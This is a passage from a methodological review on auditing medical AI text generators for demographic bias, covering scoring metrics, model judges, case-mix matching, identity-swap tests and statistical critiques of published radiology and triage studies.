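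Sentiment scores rate how positive or negative a text is, and some also rate how opinionated it is. They can detect a colder tone towards one group, but they are unreliable for medical language. "The biopsy was negative" is good news that can score as negative, and a truthful message about pancreatic cancer should not sound cheerful. Comparing sentiment between groups makes sense only when the diagnosis is the same.

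Word lists are better suited to stigma. An auditor counts terms such as "claims", "non-compliant" or "drug-seeking" per 1,000 words for each group. The count is transparent and easy to repeat, but whether a term is stigmatizing depends on context. A list that includes "denies" will flag "denies chest pain", a routine way to record an absent symptom, but miss the criticism in "we reminded her yet again to take her tablets". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model can leave its answer unchanged but add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, pain or adherence to treatment, and a word list would miss many of these. Counting words about identity is of little use in radiology because reports seldom contain even "he" or "she", as Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FairLLaVA*.

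Clinicians can catch what these measures miss, such as wrong advice given in a pleasant tone. But their time is expensive, so samples are small, and they often disagree with each other.

### How a measure can favour a group

Studies that validate a score usually compare several reports on the same X-ray. A score that does well in that comparison can still be misleading in an audit of real patients, because the audit compares different people, whose reports differ in length and in the number of abnormalities.

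A draft's ROUGE score depends partly on the length of the reference. Draft A scored 0.92 on ROUGE-1 against a 14-word reference. If the radiologist had written 30 words, including the same 12 that matched the draft, it would have scored 0.57. A group whose radiologists write longer reports can therefore get lower ROUGE scores from equally accurate drafts, and Chen and colleagues found that longer references went with lower ROUGE scores. Expert error counts have a similar problem. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled ReXVal reports from different X-rays, the radiologists' error counts had a correlation of 0.55 with report length.

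The number of positive findings matters too, partly because of a technical convention. If neither the reference nor the draft has a positive finding, F1 is zero divided by zero, and someone has to choose a value. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) gave such pairs a score of 1. Suppose that 40% of younger patients and 20% of older patients have normal X-rays, and that a model reports all of these correctly and averages 0.60 on the rest in both groups. (These figures are invented, but older patients did have significantly more disease in *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of X-ray classifiers.)

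| Score for a correct normal report | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Left out | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The same reports can score higher for younger patients, higher for older patients or equally for both, depending on a setting that many papers would mention only in an appendix. An auditor should report results for normal and abnormal X-rays separately.

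Errors in the reference texts are harder to correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all have cardiomegaly, but radiologists mention it for only 95 of the men and 80 of the women. A model that copies these omissions exactly gets perfect recall in both groups, so the audit doesn't detect the 15-point gap in care. A better model that mentions cardiomegaly for all 200 patients gets a precision of 95% for men and 80% for women. The audit would count its 20 additional mentions for women as invented findings, although they are correct.

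Schwartz and colleagues designed RadRef to avoid this problem by comparing a report with what a second model detects in the X-ray. Using this method in a fairness audit replaces one possible source of bias with another, because the second model may also be less accurate for some groups. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction* uses a more reliable but slower method. Two radiologists judged the reports for 97 X-rays against the images, and judged the original findings the same way instead of assuming they were correct.

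Labellers can also be wrong more often for some patients. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports that the original CheXpert labeller had marked "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The label was right only 64.1% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or their combination, but a study with 200 reports per group could easily miss a gap of several percentage points. Accuracy did differ by age and was lowest for patients over 80. CheXbert, a later labeller, is more accurate overall, with an F1 of 0.93 on impressions according to *CheXpert Plus*, but that average does not rule out a similar age gap.

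Finally, text can score well while omitting whatever is specific to a group. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) had a model write chest X-ray reports with several settings for how it picks each next word. When it always picked the most likely word, only 0.3% of its reports were distinct, and nearly all were standard descriptions of a normal chest. Yet these reports scored higher on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, than reports from a setting that produced 97% distinct text (0.34 versus 0.26). "Mastectomy", which radiologists wrote mainly about women, lost its association with women in the repetitive reports, and 31 other terms also lost their associations with one sex. The varied reports introduced associations that the radiologists' reports lacked. The study covered only sex, and no clinician checked whether the lost terms mattered, but its results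 are a strong reason to count distinct reports before trusting an overlap score.

### Tests of the scorers themselves

Researchers have rarely tested whether model judges treat demographic groups equally. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used model judges in healthcare, only one of which had assessed demographic bias. In 36 of the 49, the judge was a GPT model. Both that review and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warn that a judge from the same family as the model it scores may share its blind spots. If a model family tends to miss a condition in Black women, a judge from that family may overlook the omission.

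*BiasScope* (2026) lists ways a judge's scores might depend on identity, such as through names that suggest an ethnic group, but the list is not a measurement of these biases in medical text.

The most direct evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who asked models to write messages telling patients their diagnoses. Four members of the research team rated the emotional empathy of ten GPT-4o messages to African women and ten to European women. They rated the messages to African women significantly lower (p = 0.029). Ratings of the same messages by GPT-4o and Claude showed no significant difference, so model ratings may miss a gap that people notice. But the human raters saw the prompts, which stated each patient's origin and sex, so their expectations may have affected the ratings. Each group also had only ten messages, so the result justifies a larger, blinded test.

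Judges may also disagree about whether a gap exists. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models label the same medical answers on questions such as whether the answer told the patient to seek care. Average kappa between the judges was 0.118, barely better than chance. Patients who wrote with little detail were told to seek care significantly more often according to one judge's labels and significantly less often according to another's. No judge's labels showed a significant difference by gender or race. Stronger models would probably agree more, but the researchers' advice to use several judges and publish how well they agree still holds.

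An auditor can check a judge for bias by running an identity-swap test on the texts it scores. For human raters, the clinicians' original reports can serve as a control. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists' scores differed by patient sex for AI-generated reports (p = 0.002) but not for the originals (p = 0.809). If the raters had been harsher about one sex, their scores for the originals should have differed too, so the difference more likely comes from the generated text.

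### A rule for choosing

An audit should use at least one measure of clinical findings, one measure of wording and a reading by clinicians. For X-ray reports, a reasonable minimum is precision and recall on positive findings, ROUGE-L, and a check by radiologists of sample reports from every intersectional group against the images. GREEN or RadMatch can add detail about the kinds of error. Advice may have no reference text, so clinicians can check each message against a list of required points, and the audit can assess wording with reading level and a word list.

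The clinicians judging the texts should not know the patient's race or which texts a model wrote, nor the patient's sex and age where the case allows. The auditor should decide on the measures, the labels and how to treat normal reports before seeing any group's results. If different measures show different groups to be worse off, the auditor should publish each result separately, because averaging ROUGE and finding recall would hide the difference.

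## Comparing reports generated for real patients

In an observational audit, the auditor scores the reports that a model generates for real patients and compares the scores between groups. The auditor changes nothing about the patients, so the groups can differ in their illnesses, in how often they visit the hospital and in how radiologists write about them. Most of the auditor's work is separating the effects of these differences from differences in how well the model performs for each group.

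### Building the comparison

The auditor first links each report to the patient's recorded attributes, which can be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Patients reported their own race and sex, but the linked records give each patient's age at first admission, so someone first admitted at 63 and X-rayed at 66 would count as under 65. One patient in the test data for UniRG-CXR is listed as 89 in one field and 92 in the request for the X-ray.

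Researchers also merge racial categories in different ways. Chen and colleagues compared Black with White patients, who together made up about 82% of their data. Bhosale and colleagues reduced nine labels to four and put everyone else in "Others". Liu and colleagues, who built UniRG-CXR, compared White with non-White patients, so their results cannot show whether Black women and Asian women got reports of different quality.

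Noting which attributes the model received also helps, because a gap could come from the text it was given as well as from the image. The context printed with Liu and colleagues' sample reports, for example, includes the patient's age and sex.

The second step is to keep one report per patient. A patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every day, and twenty reports on one man are much weaker evidence about men than reports on twenty men. Alternatively, the auditor can keep every report and calculate the uncertainty by patient, for example with a bootstrap. In a bootstrap, a computer draws many random samples from the data, with repeats, and recalculates the gap for each. The spread of the results estimates the sampling error. The computer should draw patients rather than individual reports, so that all of a patient's reports are included or left out together.

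Chen and colleagues say that when a patient had several X-rays and reports, they randomly picked one case. But they divided 104,379 cases into training, validation and test sets, and MIMIC-CXR covers only about 65,000 patients, so some patients must have contributed more than one case. The test set may still have had no repeat patients, but anyone reusing the design should count patients as well as reports.

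The result can also depend on which report the auditor keeps for each patient. On MIMIC-CXR, UniRG-CXR scored 1.23 (1/RadCliQ, higher is better) on patients' first X-rays and 1.36 on their second, when it could consult the earlier image and report. If one group has more repeat visits, choosing reports at random will give that group more of the easier ones. Comparing only first visits avoids this.

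The auditor then scores each text, compares the averages on one attribute at a time, and crosses the attributes. The groups shrink quickly at this last step. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* gives these counts for a MIMIC-CXR test set of 7,584 records:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,880 | 2,205 |
| Black | 576 | 924 |
| Hispanic | 325 | 375 |
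| Asian | 133 | 166 |

About a tenth of the men in this set were over 80. If that also held for Asian men, the group of Asian men over 80 would have about 13 records.

Crossing the attributes also corrects an error in the single-attribute figures. In this test set, 25% of the women are Black, compared with 15% of the men. Suppose a model's reports score 5 points higher for Black patients, and sex makes no difference. Women would still average about half a point above men, because a larger share of them are Black. Comparing women with men within each racial group would show no difference.

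### Matching the case mix

Case mix is the combination of conditions in a group of patients. Models detect some conditions much more easily than others, so two groups with different conditions can get different scores even if the model treats similar cases the same way in both groups.

Detection rates can differ greatly between conditions. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models yes/no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, found 95% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) but only 38% of cases of pneumothorax. Suppose 80 of 100 men have atelectasis and the other 20 have pneumothorax, while among 100 women, 50 have each condition. With those detection rates for both sexes, the model would find 83% of the men's conditions and 66% of the women's, a 17-point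 gap even though it was equally good for men and women with the same condition.

Kale and Bajwa designed their test to prevent this. They sorted ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, by two sexes, three age bands, seven findings, and whether the finding was present, which gave 84 cells. They drew 72 X-rays for each cell, or 6,048 in all, so each combination of sex and age band had 1,008 questions with the same findings in the same proportions. They also checked how the hospital had taken the images, because hospitals often X-ray very ill patients from front to back instead of back to front. The share of front-to-back images differed by 3.1 percentage points between the sexes and 5.8 across age bands, which they considered too little to explain the demographic results.

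The study found no difference by sex or age after correcting for 16 statistical tests. The 6,048 questions came from 4,054 patients, so it used a bootstrap by patient to account for repeats. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.051, presumably about five percentage points of accuracy, so the result is decent evidence against large gaps but weak evidence against small ones.

This null result supports only a narrow conclusion. The collection has no data on race, and the models answered yes-or-no questions about single findings, which are easier to score than written reports. Three of the five models were also close to guessing, with overall accuracies of 50.2%, 51.8% and 53.4% on a set where guessing gets 50%, so they had little room to do worse for women. The results for MedGemma and Lingshu are more informative because both models clearly beat chance.

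A matched test needs enough data in every cell, so it can also leave out the patients and conditions for which data are scarce. Kale and Bajwa had to drop pneumonia because the collection had only five positive X-rays of men over 80, and they merged the two oldest age bands into one.

Auditors with less data can reweight or resample instead. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resampled its MIMIC-CXR test data so that demographic groups were equally represented and had the same disease prevalence. A simpler method is to score each finding separately and average the scores using the same weights for every group. In the example above, any fixed weights would reduce the 17-point gap to zero.

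An audit should also publish the unmatched scores, so that a hospital can see which of its patients get the bad reports. If a model is poor at finding pneumothorax and young men have it more often, they will get more bad reports even if the model reads their X-rays as well as other people's. Matched scores would hide this difference, because developers use them to check whether the model treats equal cases equally.

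Even with a matched case mix, the auditor needs separate figures for precision and recall. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which X-ray classifiers ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in each racial group. But when the researchers applied one cut-off score to everyone, the groups had different error rates. A generated report has a cut-off built in, since it either mentions a pneumothorax or doesn't. A model could miss more real findings in one group and invent more in another, and these differences could cancel out in a combined score.

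### What Chen and colleagues found

The best-known observational study of generated clinical text is the one that Chen and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in April 2025. It covers three tasks:

- writing a report from a chest X-ray, with R2Gen, a model built for this purpose
- summarising a radiologist's findings as an impression, with BART-large, a general text model
- summarising research papers from PubMed, a database of medical literature, with BART-base and Llama 2 13B

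The first two tasks used MIMIC-CXR, with 1,341 test cases. If these had the same racial mix as the training data, about 850 were from White patients and 260 from Black patients. Chen and colleagues scored the texts with three versions of ROUGE and with the precision, recall and F1 of the CheXpert labels. They compared groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the scores from two groups together and checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher.

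Most of the single-attribute differences were statistically significant. These were the higher-scoring groups for the two X-ray tasks:

| Attribute | Higher on ROUGE | Higher on CheXpert (usually) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women |
| Age | Under 65 | 65 and over |
| Race | Black | White |

The ROUGE pattern held in both tasks. The CheXpert pattern held in 15 of 18 settings.

The advantage for women is the opposite of what earlier work on classifiers had suggested. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, an earlier study found that X-ray classifiers more often wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy if they were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. An auditor who tested only whether those groups did worse would have missed the gap against men in Chen and colleagues' data.

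The researchers compared pairs of intersectional groups defined by sex and race, sex and age, or race and age. They report significant differences in 16 of 18 comparisons, and a larger CheXpert gap between Black men and White women than between Black and White patients or between men and women. They conclude that patients who belong to two underserved groups are more likely to get worse text, and describe the biases as compounded.

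### Testing those claims

The count of 16 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues say they highlighted the groups with the largest disparities, so the 18 comparisons were not chosen in advance. Picking the largest gaps after seeing the data makes significant results more likely, even apart from the groups' smaller size. The measures also overlap heavily. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all measure shared wording, and F1 is calculated from precision and recall, so one real difference between two groups can produce several significant results.

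On CheXpert, women scored above men and White patients above Black patients, so the gap between White women and Black men combines both differences. As in the earlier worked example, such a gap is larger than either single-attribute gap even without an interaction. The article compares only the sizes of the gaps, so it gives no evidence of an interaction, although the gap may still harm Black men.

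Which group scores lowest also depends on the measure. Adding the separate effects of sex and race would put White men last on ROUGE and Black men last on CheXpert. Adding those of sex and age would put older men last on ROUGE and younger men last on CheXpert. None of these results supports a general claim that Black women get the worst generated reports. For the reasons given in the previous section, the CheXpert result deserves more weight than the ROUGE result in judging how well the reports describe the patient's illness. But Chen and colleagues did not match the groups on findings, and they found that reports with more positive labels had higher CheXpert scores, so some of the gap could come from case mix.

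The article's summary measure is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues call it the Metric-Aware Fairness Difference (MFD), and they define it in two incompatible ways. In the text, it is the average score of the best group minus that of the worst. In the formula, it is

MFD = (1/n) × Σ |score of case i in group 1 − score of case i in group 2|

which takes the difference between two individual cases, ignores its sign, and averages over all the pairs. The distinction matters a great deal. Suppose half the reports in each group score 0.2 and the other half score 0.8. The groups have the same average, so the MFD in the text is 0. If the cases are paired at random, half the pairs will differ by 0.6, so the MFD in the formula is about 0.3.

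The formula also lacks a rule for pairing cases across groups. Case 1 among the women and case 1 among the men are different people with different X-rays, so sorting either list differently would change the result. If the groups have different numbers of patients, some cases have no partner. The first definition is the sensible one, and Bhosale and colleagues unambiguously use the same calculation under the name "fairness gap". But readers cannot tell which definition produced the MFD values that Chen and colleagues report, including those they use to judge their repair method.

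The article's description of the data has a smaller inconsistency. It lists 46,336 cases under 65 and 55,902 aged 65 or over, but it gives the younger group as 54.67% of the total and the older group as 45.32%, the reverse of what those counts give. The article later states that older patients had fewer training cases, which agrees with the percentages and contradicts the counts.

The PubMed results provide little evidence about patients. The groups compared are sets of research papers, sorted by subject labels such as "female" or "aged", and a paper about both sexes counts in both groups. Papers about humans and papers about animals also got significantly different scores, which shows that the test picks up ordinary differences in subject matter. Such differences could also explain why papers on younger and older people scored differently. Llama 2 13B was the only large language model in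 the study, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on this task, so the study provides no evidence on how such a model treats different patients.

The study is good evidence that text quality can differ between groups and that the direction of the difference can depend on the measure. But its models are all old (R2Gen and BART date from around 2020 and Llama 2 from 2023), so a hospital can't use the results to predict how a model it might buy today would perform.

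### UniRG-CXR and the meaning of a null result

Liu and colleagues tested UniRG-CXR, a much newer model, on 200 studies from CheXpert Plus and published its results for crossed groups, which few developers do. The scores are again reciprocals of RadCliQ, and the differences are calculated from unrounded values.

| | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.01 | 1.02 | −0.01 |
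| White patients | 1.13 | 1.03 | +0.11 |
| Non-White patients | 0.92 | 1.04 | −0.12 |

White women had the best reports of the four groups and non-White women had the worst, while race made almost no difference among men. An audit by sex alone would find no gap here. The interaction is −0.12 − 0.11 = −0.23. The pattern resembles the invented example of gaps that cancel out, except that there is also a visible gap by race, with White patients ahead by 0.10 overall and by 0.22 among women.

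Liu and colleagues made 12 comparisons between groups and found no statistically significant differences, which they say indicates "equitable performance across demographics". They also point out that every group's score was higher than the second-best model's, but this compares models rather than groups of patients. A hospital could adopt the better model for everyone and still give some patients worse reports than others.

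The conclusion does not follow from the test, because a non-significant result can mean either that the groups are alike or that there are too few patients to tell. With 200 studies, four groups would have 50 each on average. At that size, two groups have to differ by more than half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary) for a test to detect the difference four times out of five.

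The published figures also show that the comparison has limited precision. Liu and colleagues divide the gap by its standard error and treat a result above 1.96 as significant. The gap of 0.22 between White and non-White women was not significant, so its standard error must be at least 0.11. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from zero or below to 0.44 or above. The data are equally compatible with no gap among women and with a gap twice the observed size.

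The gap between the two groups of women is about as large as UniRG-CXR's lead over an earlier model, MedVersa, which was 0.21 on a private collection of 11,815 X-rays. Liu and colleagues describe their gains on unseen data as substantial, and the lead over MedVersa was significant at p < 0.0001. Much of the difference in significance between the two results comes from the number of X-rays.

The 12 comparisons also leave out some combinations, including White against non-White patients under 60. All patients under 60 averaged 0.99, and the White patients among them averaged 1.11. If the two racial groups were equally large, the non-White patients would have averaged about 0.87, a gap of 0.24, which is larger than any in the published list. This is a rough estimate because the group sizes are unknown, but it suggests the missing comparison would have been worth including.

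These data don't show whether UniRG-CXR serves non-White women badly, because some large gaps will occur by chance among a dozen comparisons on 200 studies. Liu and colleagues could learn more from the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies on which they also evaluated the model, since Chen and colleagues had already linked MIMIC-CXR to patients' race. To claim equity, Liu and colleagues would need to state the largest gap they consider acceptable and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit.

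### Baseline gaps in the FairLLaVA study

Bhosale and colleagues developed FairLLaVA as a repair method, but they first measured the gaps in existing models, so their paper is also useful as an audit. Of the 2,000 MIMIC-CXR test cases they break down by group, 1,381 came from White patients, 427 from Black patients, 77 from Asian patients, 51 from Hispanic patients and a few from other patients.

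More training data did not guarantee better reports. White patients were the largest group, but their reports did not score highest with any of the existing models on either word overlap (BLEU-4) or clinical errors (GREEN). Reports for Black patients almost always scored highest on both measures. Chen and colleagues had found that reports for Black patients scored higher on wording but lower on clinical findings, a split that did not appear with these models. Neither study supports a fixed ranking of racial groups.

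One of the existing models, LLaVA-Rad, was built to write chest X-ray reports. The next table shows its gaps between the best and worst groups, in points out of 100. For the columns headed "others fixed", Bhosale and colleagues compared groups only among patients who shared the other attributes, for example comparing age groups among White women.

| Attribute | RadGraph-F1 | RadGraph-F1, others fixed | GREEN | GREEN, others fixed |
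|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6.2 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Age | 20.0 | 10.4 | 16.9 | 17.3 |
| Sex | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Holding the other attributes fixed roughly halved the RadGraph-F1 gaps, so some of the apparent effect of age may come from differences in race or sex between the age groups. The GREEN gaps by age and sex did not shrink. Age had the largest gap on both measures, and an audit limited to race and sex would have missed it. However, the youngest group had only 87 cases, and the gap between the best and worst groups tends to be overestimated when some groups are small. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps vary a lot when they resample the data.

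A model can have a small gap between groups and still write poor reports for everyone. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had a GREEN gap of only 1.9 points by race, but its overall score was 16.1, compared with 35.8 for LLaVA-Rad. An audit that publishes a gap should always include the scores used to calculate it.

Bhosale and colleagues also tried to pair each X-ray with the most similar one from a different demographic group with the same CheXpert labels, and measured the gap across these pairs. For LLaVA-Rad, the GREEN gap by sex was 21.6 points, about nine times the 2.3-point gap between the averages for women and men. The researchers interpret a large gap between matched patients as a sign that the model relies on demographic cues.

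That interpretation needs a control. The method probably averages the size of the difference within each pair. If so, it has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' formula, because any two reports can differ in quality and those differences don't cancel out. Two women with similar X-rays might also get scores 20 points apart. An auditor who uses matched pairs should also match women with women and men with men, and count only how much more the mixed pairs differ than the same-sex pairs.

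The labels used for matching need checking too. In Bhosale and colleagues' test data, 74% of the youngest group were labeled as having a pneumothorax. That is implausibly high even for a hospital, and the labeling probably counted phrases like "no pneumothorax" as positive. If the matching used the same labels, it could have paired a patient who had a collapsed lung with one whose lungs were normal.

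## Testing a model by changing only the patient's stated identity

The main difficulty in comparing real patients is that different groups have different illnesses. An identity-swap test, which changes only the patient's stated identity, avoids this by giving every group the same cases. It also needs fewer patients, because one emergency record can produce a version for each of twelve intersectional groups, including groups the hospital rarely sees.

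Most identity-swap tests have scored short answers, such as a triage level or a decision about an opioid. Some show large differences between intersectional groups, while a November 2026 audit of pain treatment found almost none.

### When the answer should stay the same

Lee and colleagues, who wrote *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, express the assumption behind the test as an equation:

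f(case, identity A) = f(case, identity B)

Here f is the model's answer. When the answer is a triage level, the auditor can compare the levels directly. Two visit notes can differ in wording and be equally good, so for longer text the auditor compares a score, such as the share of the patient's symptoms that each note mentions.

To measure an interaction between race and sex, the auditor needs four versions of each case. The auditor calculates the interaction for every case and averages the results.

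Treating any change in the model's output as bias assumes that the patient's identity should not affect the medical decision. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sex can justify a different triage decision, but they assume that it should not, because the guidelines for the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale, have no explicit rules based on demographics. For race, the assumption is usually reasonable, although sickle cell disease is much more common among Black Americans, and a model that considers it sooner in a Black patient with bone pain may be right. For age, the assumption often fails. Chest pain is more likely to be a heart attack at 75 than at 25, and a model that ignored this would be worse.

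*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of sex bias in emergency triage, handled this by excluding obstetric visits and leaving another 22 sex-linked cases, such as prostate complaints, unswapped. It never changed a patient's age, but swapping sex within each age band can still show whether the effect of sex depends on age. Another option is to have clinicians mark in advance which answers should change. The auditor can then also count the times a model fails to make a change it should have made.

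### Choosing the cue and the case

An auditor can state a patient's identity ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or imply it with a name ("Lakisha Washington, age 38"). Young and Matthews (2026) used both cues in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* Developers train models to be careful about race, so stating it may produce a guarded answer that a name would not. A name is closer to how identity appears in many real notes, but it also suggests a generation, a social class and a region, so a difference in the model's answers for two names may not be due to race.

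Using several names for each intersectional group reduces that second problem. When names were the cue in the pain audit, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The audit used two names for White men. On a scale from 0 to 10, the other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker's but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the model would have seemed to favour everyone else. Young and Matthews did not formally test this difference between the names, so it illustrates the risk but does not prove that the name was responsible.

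A version with no stated identity is not a fully neutral control, because the way the identity is left out can change a model's answer. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) used two such controls in a test on dental X-rays. One gave the patient's race and sex as "Not stated", and the other omitted both fields. Some models answered differently depending on which control they received. Comparing the identity groups directly with each other avoids having to choose a control.

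The case must also leave the model something to decide. In a pilot for the pain audit, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of their answers. An audit based on those cases would have found no bias because the models were not assessing anyone's pain, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

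### Measuring the noise

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0, the setting at which the software should always choose the most likely next word. An auditor has to know how often this happens, which is called the noise floor, before calling a changed answer bias.

The main test in *EQUITRIAGE* used 9,346 pairs of cases based on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The two versions in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The researchers also tested a possible remedy by removing the name, age and sex from every pair and making the pronouns neutral. This made the two versions identical, so the test also gives an estimate of the noise floor. The estimate is approximate because the model's output may be more or less stable on the shortened text than on the original.

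| Model | Level changed when sex and name changed | Level changed on identical text | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The last column is for the main test. A change against women means that the woman's version got the less urgent level.

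Young and Matthews set 5% in advance as the limit for random variation, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender because all five exceeded it. That does not follow for the last three models in the table, because their answers changed about as often, or more often, when the text stayed the same. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Random changes should go against women and men about equally often, and DeepSeek's did on identical text, with a ratio of 1.00. When the patient's sex was stated, the ratio was 2.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.90 to 2.44. So DeepSeek does treat women's cases as less urgent, although its rate of changed answers does not show this. An audit should report both the rate and the direction of changes.

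Using the same random seed for both versions of a case can reduce the noise. A seed is a number that fixes the software's sequence of random choices, so the two answers should differ less by chance. In the pain audit, answers changed with identity less often when the seed was the same than when it differed, by a median of about 11% across settings. The benefit was large for some models and absent for half of those that accepted a seed, including all those with reasoning switched on.

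Seed pairing can also make identity seem to have less effect than random noise if the two rates come from different kinds of pairs. With explicit labels, Gemma 3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in 17.9% of repeats with a new seed, but in only 5.7% of comparisons between identities with the same seed. The first rate includes the effect of changing the seed, and the second does not. When the identities also had different seeds, the rate was 19.3%, close to the 17.9% noise floor.

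The software that runs the model should stay the same too. In a follow-up to *EQUITRIAGE*, changing only the patient's sex altered 19.2% of Gemini's answers, and changing only the name, to another of the same sex and race, altered 18.5%. Both figures are higher than the 11.7% for changing sex and name together. But the new answers came through a different online service from the original ones, which probably caused many of the changes. For DeepSeek, the follow-up used one service throughout. Changing the name alone shifted the answers in no consistent direction (a ratio of 1.02), while changing the sex alone gave a ratio of 1.57.

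Finally, the auditor should work out the smallest effect the test could find. For a difference between two versions of a case, the pain audit used this formula:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired answers, and n is the number of pairs. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If s is half a triage level, a test with 190 cases can detect a difference of 0.10 levels, and one with 50 cases can detect a difference of 0.20. An interaction combines four answers, so if their noise is independent, the smallest detectable interaction is about 1.4 times the smallest detectable difference between two answers.

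Adding cases is better than running the same few cases more often. The first part of the pain audit had 30 or 60 pairs for each comparison, but they came from only six cases. When the researchers counted cases instead of answers, the lowest p-value they could get was 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

### Twelve versions of each emergency patient

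Lee and colleagues started with a public set of 205 emergency patients and removed those with mostly missing data. They made 12 versions of each remaining case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. The total was 2,280 scenarios, which implies that 190 patients remained. Seven models assigned each version a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, so a lower average means higher priority.

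The largest gap was in the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.046 | 2.753 | −0.293 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2.553 | 2.384 | −0.169 |

White men had the lowest priority of all 12 groups, and Native Hawaiian women had the highest. If the effects of race and sex were additive, Native Hawaiian women would average 3.046 − 0.293 − 0.493 = 2.260. Their actual average was 2.384, so the interaction is +0.124. The gap between the two groups is compounded because, at 0.662 levels, it is larger than the gap for either attribute alone. But the attributes did not reinforce each other, since the gap is smaller than the sum of the two separate gaps, 0.786.

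No single rule for how race and sex combine fits all the results. GPT-4o-mini gave Black men and Black women the same average, 2.584, although its averages for White men and White women differed. Claude 3 Sonnet put Asian women 0.453 levels ahead of Asian men but White women only 0.095 ahead of White men, so the effect for Asian women was larger than the sum of the separate race and sex effects.

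The paper's text includes the claim that White men were the least prioritised group for every model. Its own table of results contradicts this:

| Model | Lowest priority | Highest priority | Gap in levels | Patients that fit the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | White men | American Indian men, Native Hawaiian men | 0.058 | 190 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Black men | Hispanic men | 0.084 | 190 |
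| GPT-4o-mini | White men | Native Hawaiian women | 0.662 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | American Indian men and women | Hispanic men | 0.295 | 44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | American Indian men | Native Hawaiian women | 0.634 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | White men, Asian men | Black women | 0.572 | 42 |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian men | Native Hawaiian women | 0.068 | 190 |

White men came last for three of the seven models, including one tie. According to the text, every model showed a significant bias, but Gemini and o3-mini had no significant difference by sex, race or the combination of the two.

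The last column of the table relies on triage levels being whole numbers, which means an average over 190 patients must be a whole number divided by 190. The averages for GPT-4o-mini don't fit 190 patients, but they all fit 65. The four models with the largest gaps have averages that fit between 42 and 65 patients. This may be harmless, for example if some answers were unusable. But if the missing patients were those who got the same level under every identity, leaving them out would exaggerate the gaps. In that case, GPT-4o-mini's largest gap across all 190 patients would be 0.23 levels instead of 0.66. Its interaction of 0.124 amounts to eight triage levels in total across 65 patients, and without a noise floor it is impossible to tell whether that is more than chance.

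A significant result for sex and race together also may not show that the two interact. Lee and colleagues seem to have tested whether the 12 groups differ in any way, and race alone could make that test significant. For Llama 3.1, the result was significant for race and for the combination, but not for sex. Detecting an interaction requires a separate test, such as whether the difference between women and men varies by race.

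The models with the largest gaps tended to give lower priority to White patients and to men. Even with the problems above, these results don't support a simple expectation that models put Black women last. Lee and colleagues note that the pattern is the reverse of the usual disparities in healthcare and suggest that safety training may have caused it, but they did not test that explanation.

### A sex gap that depends on age

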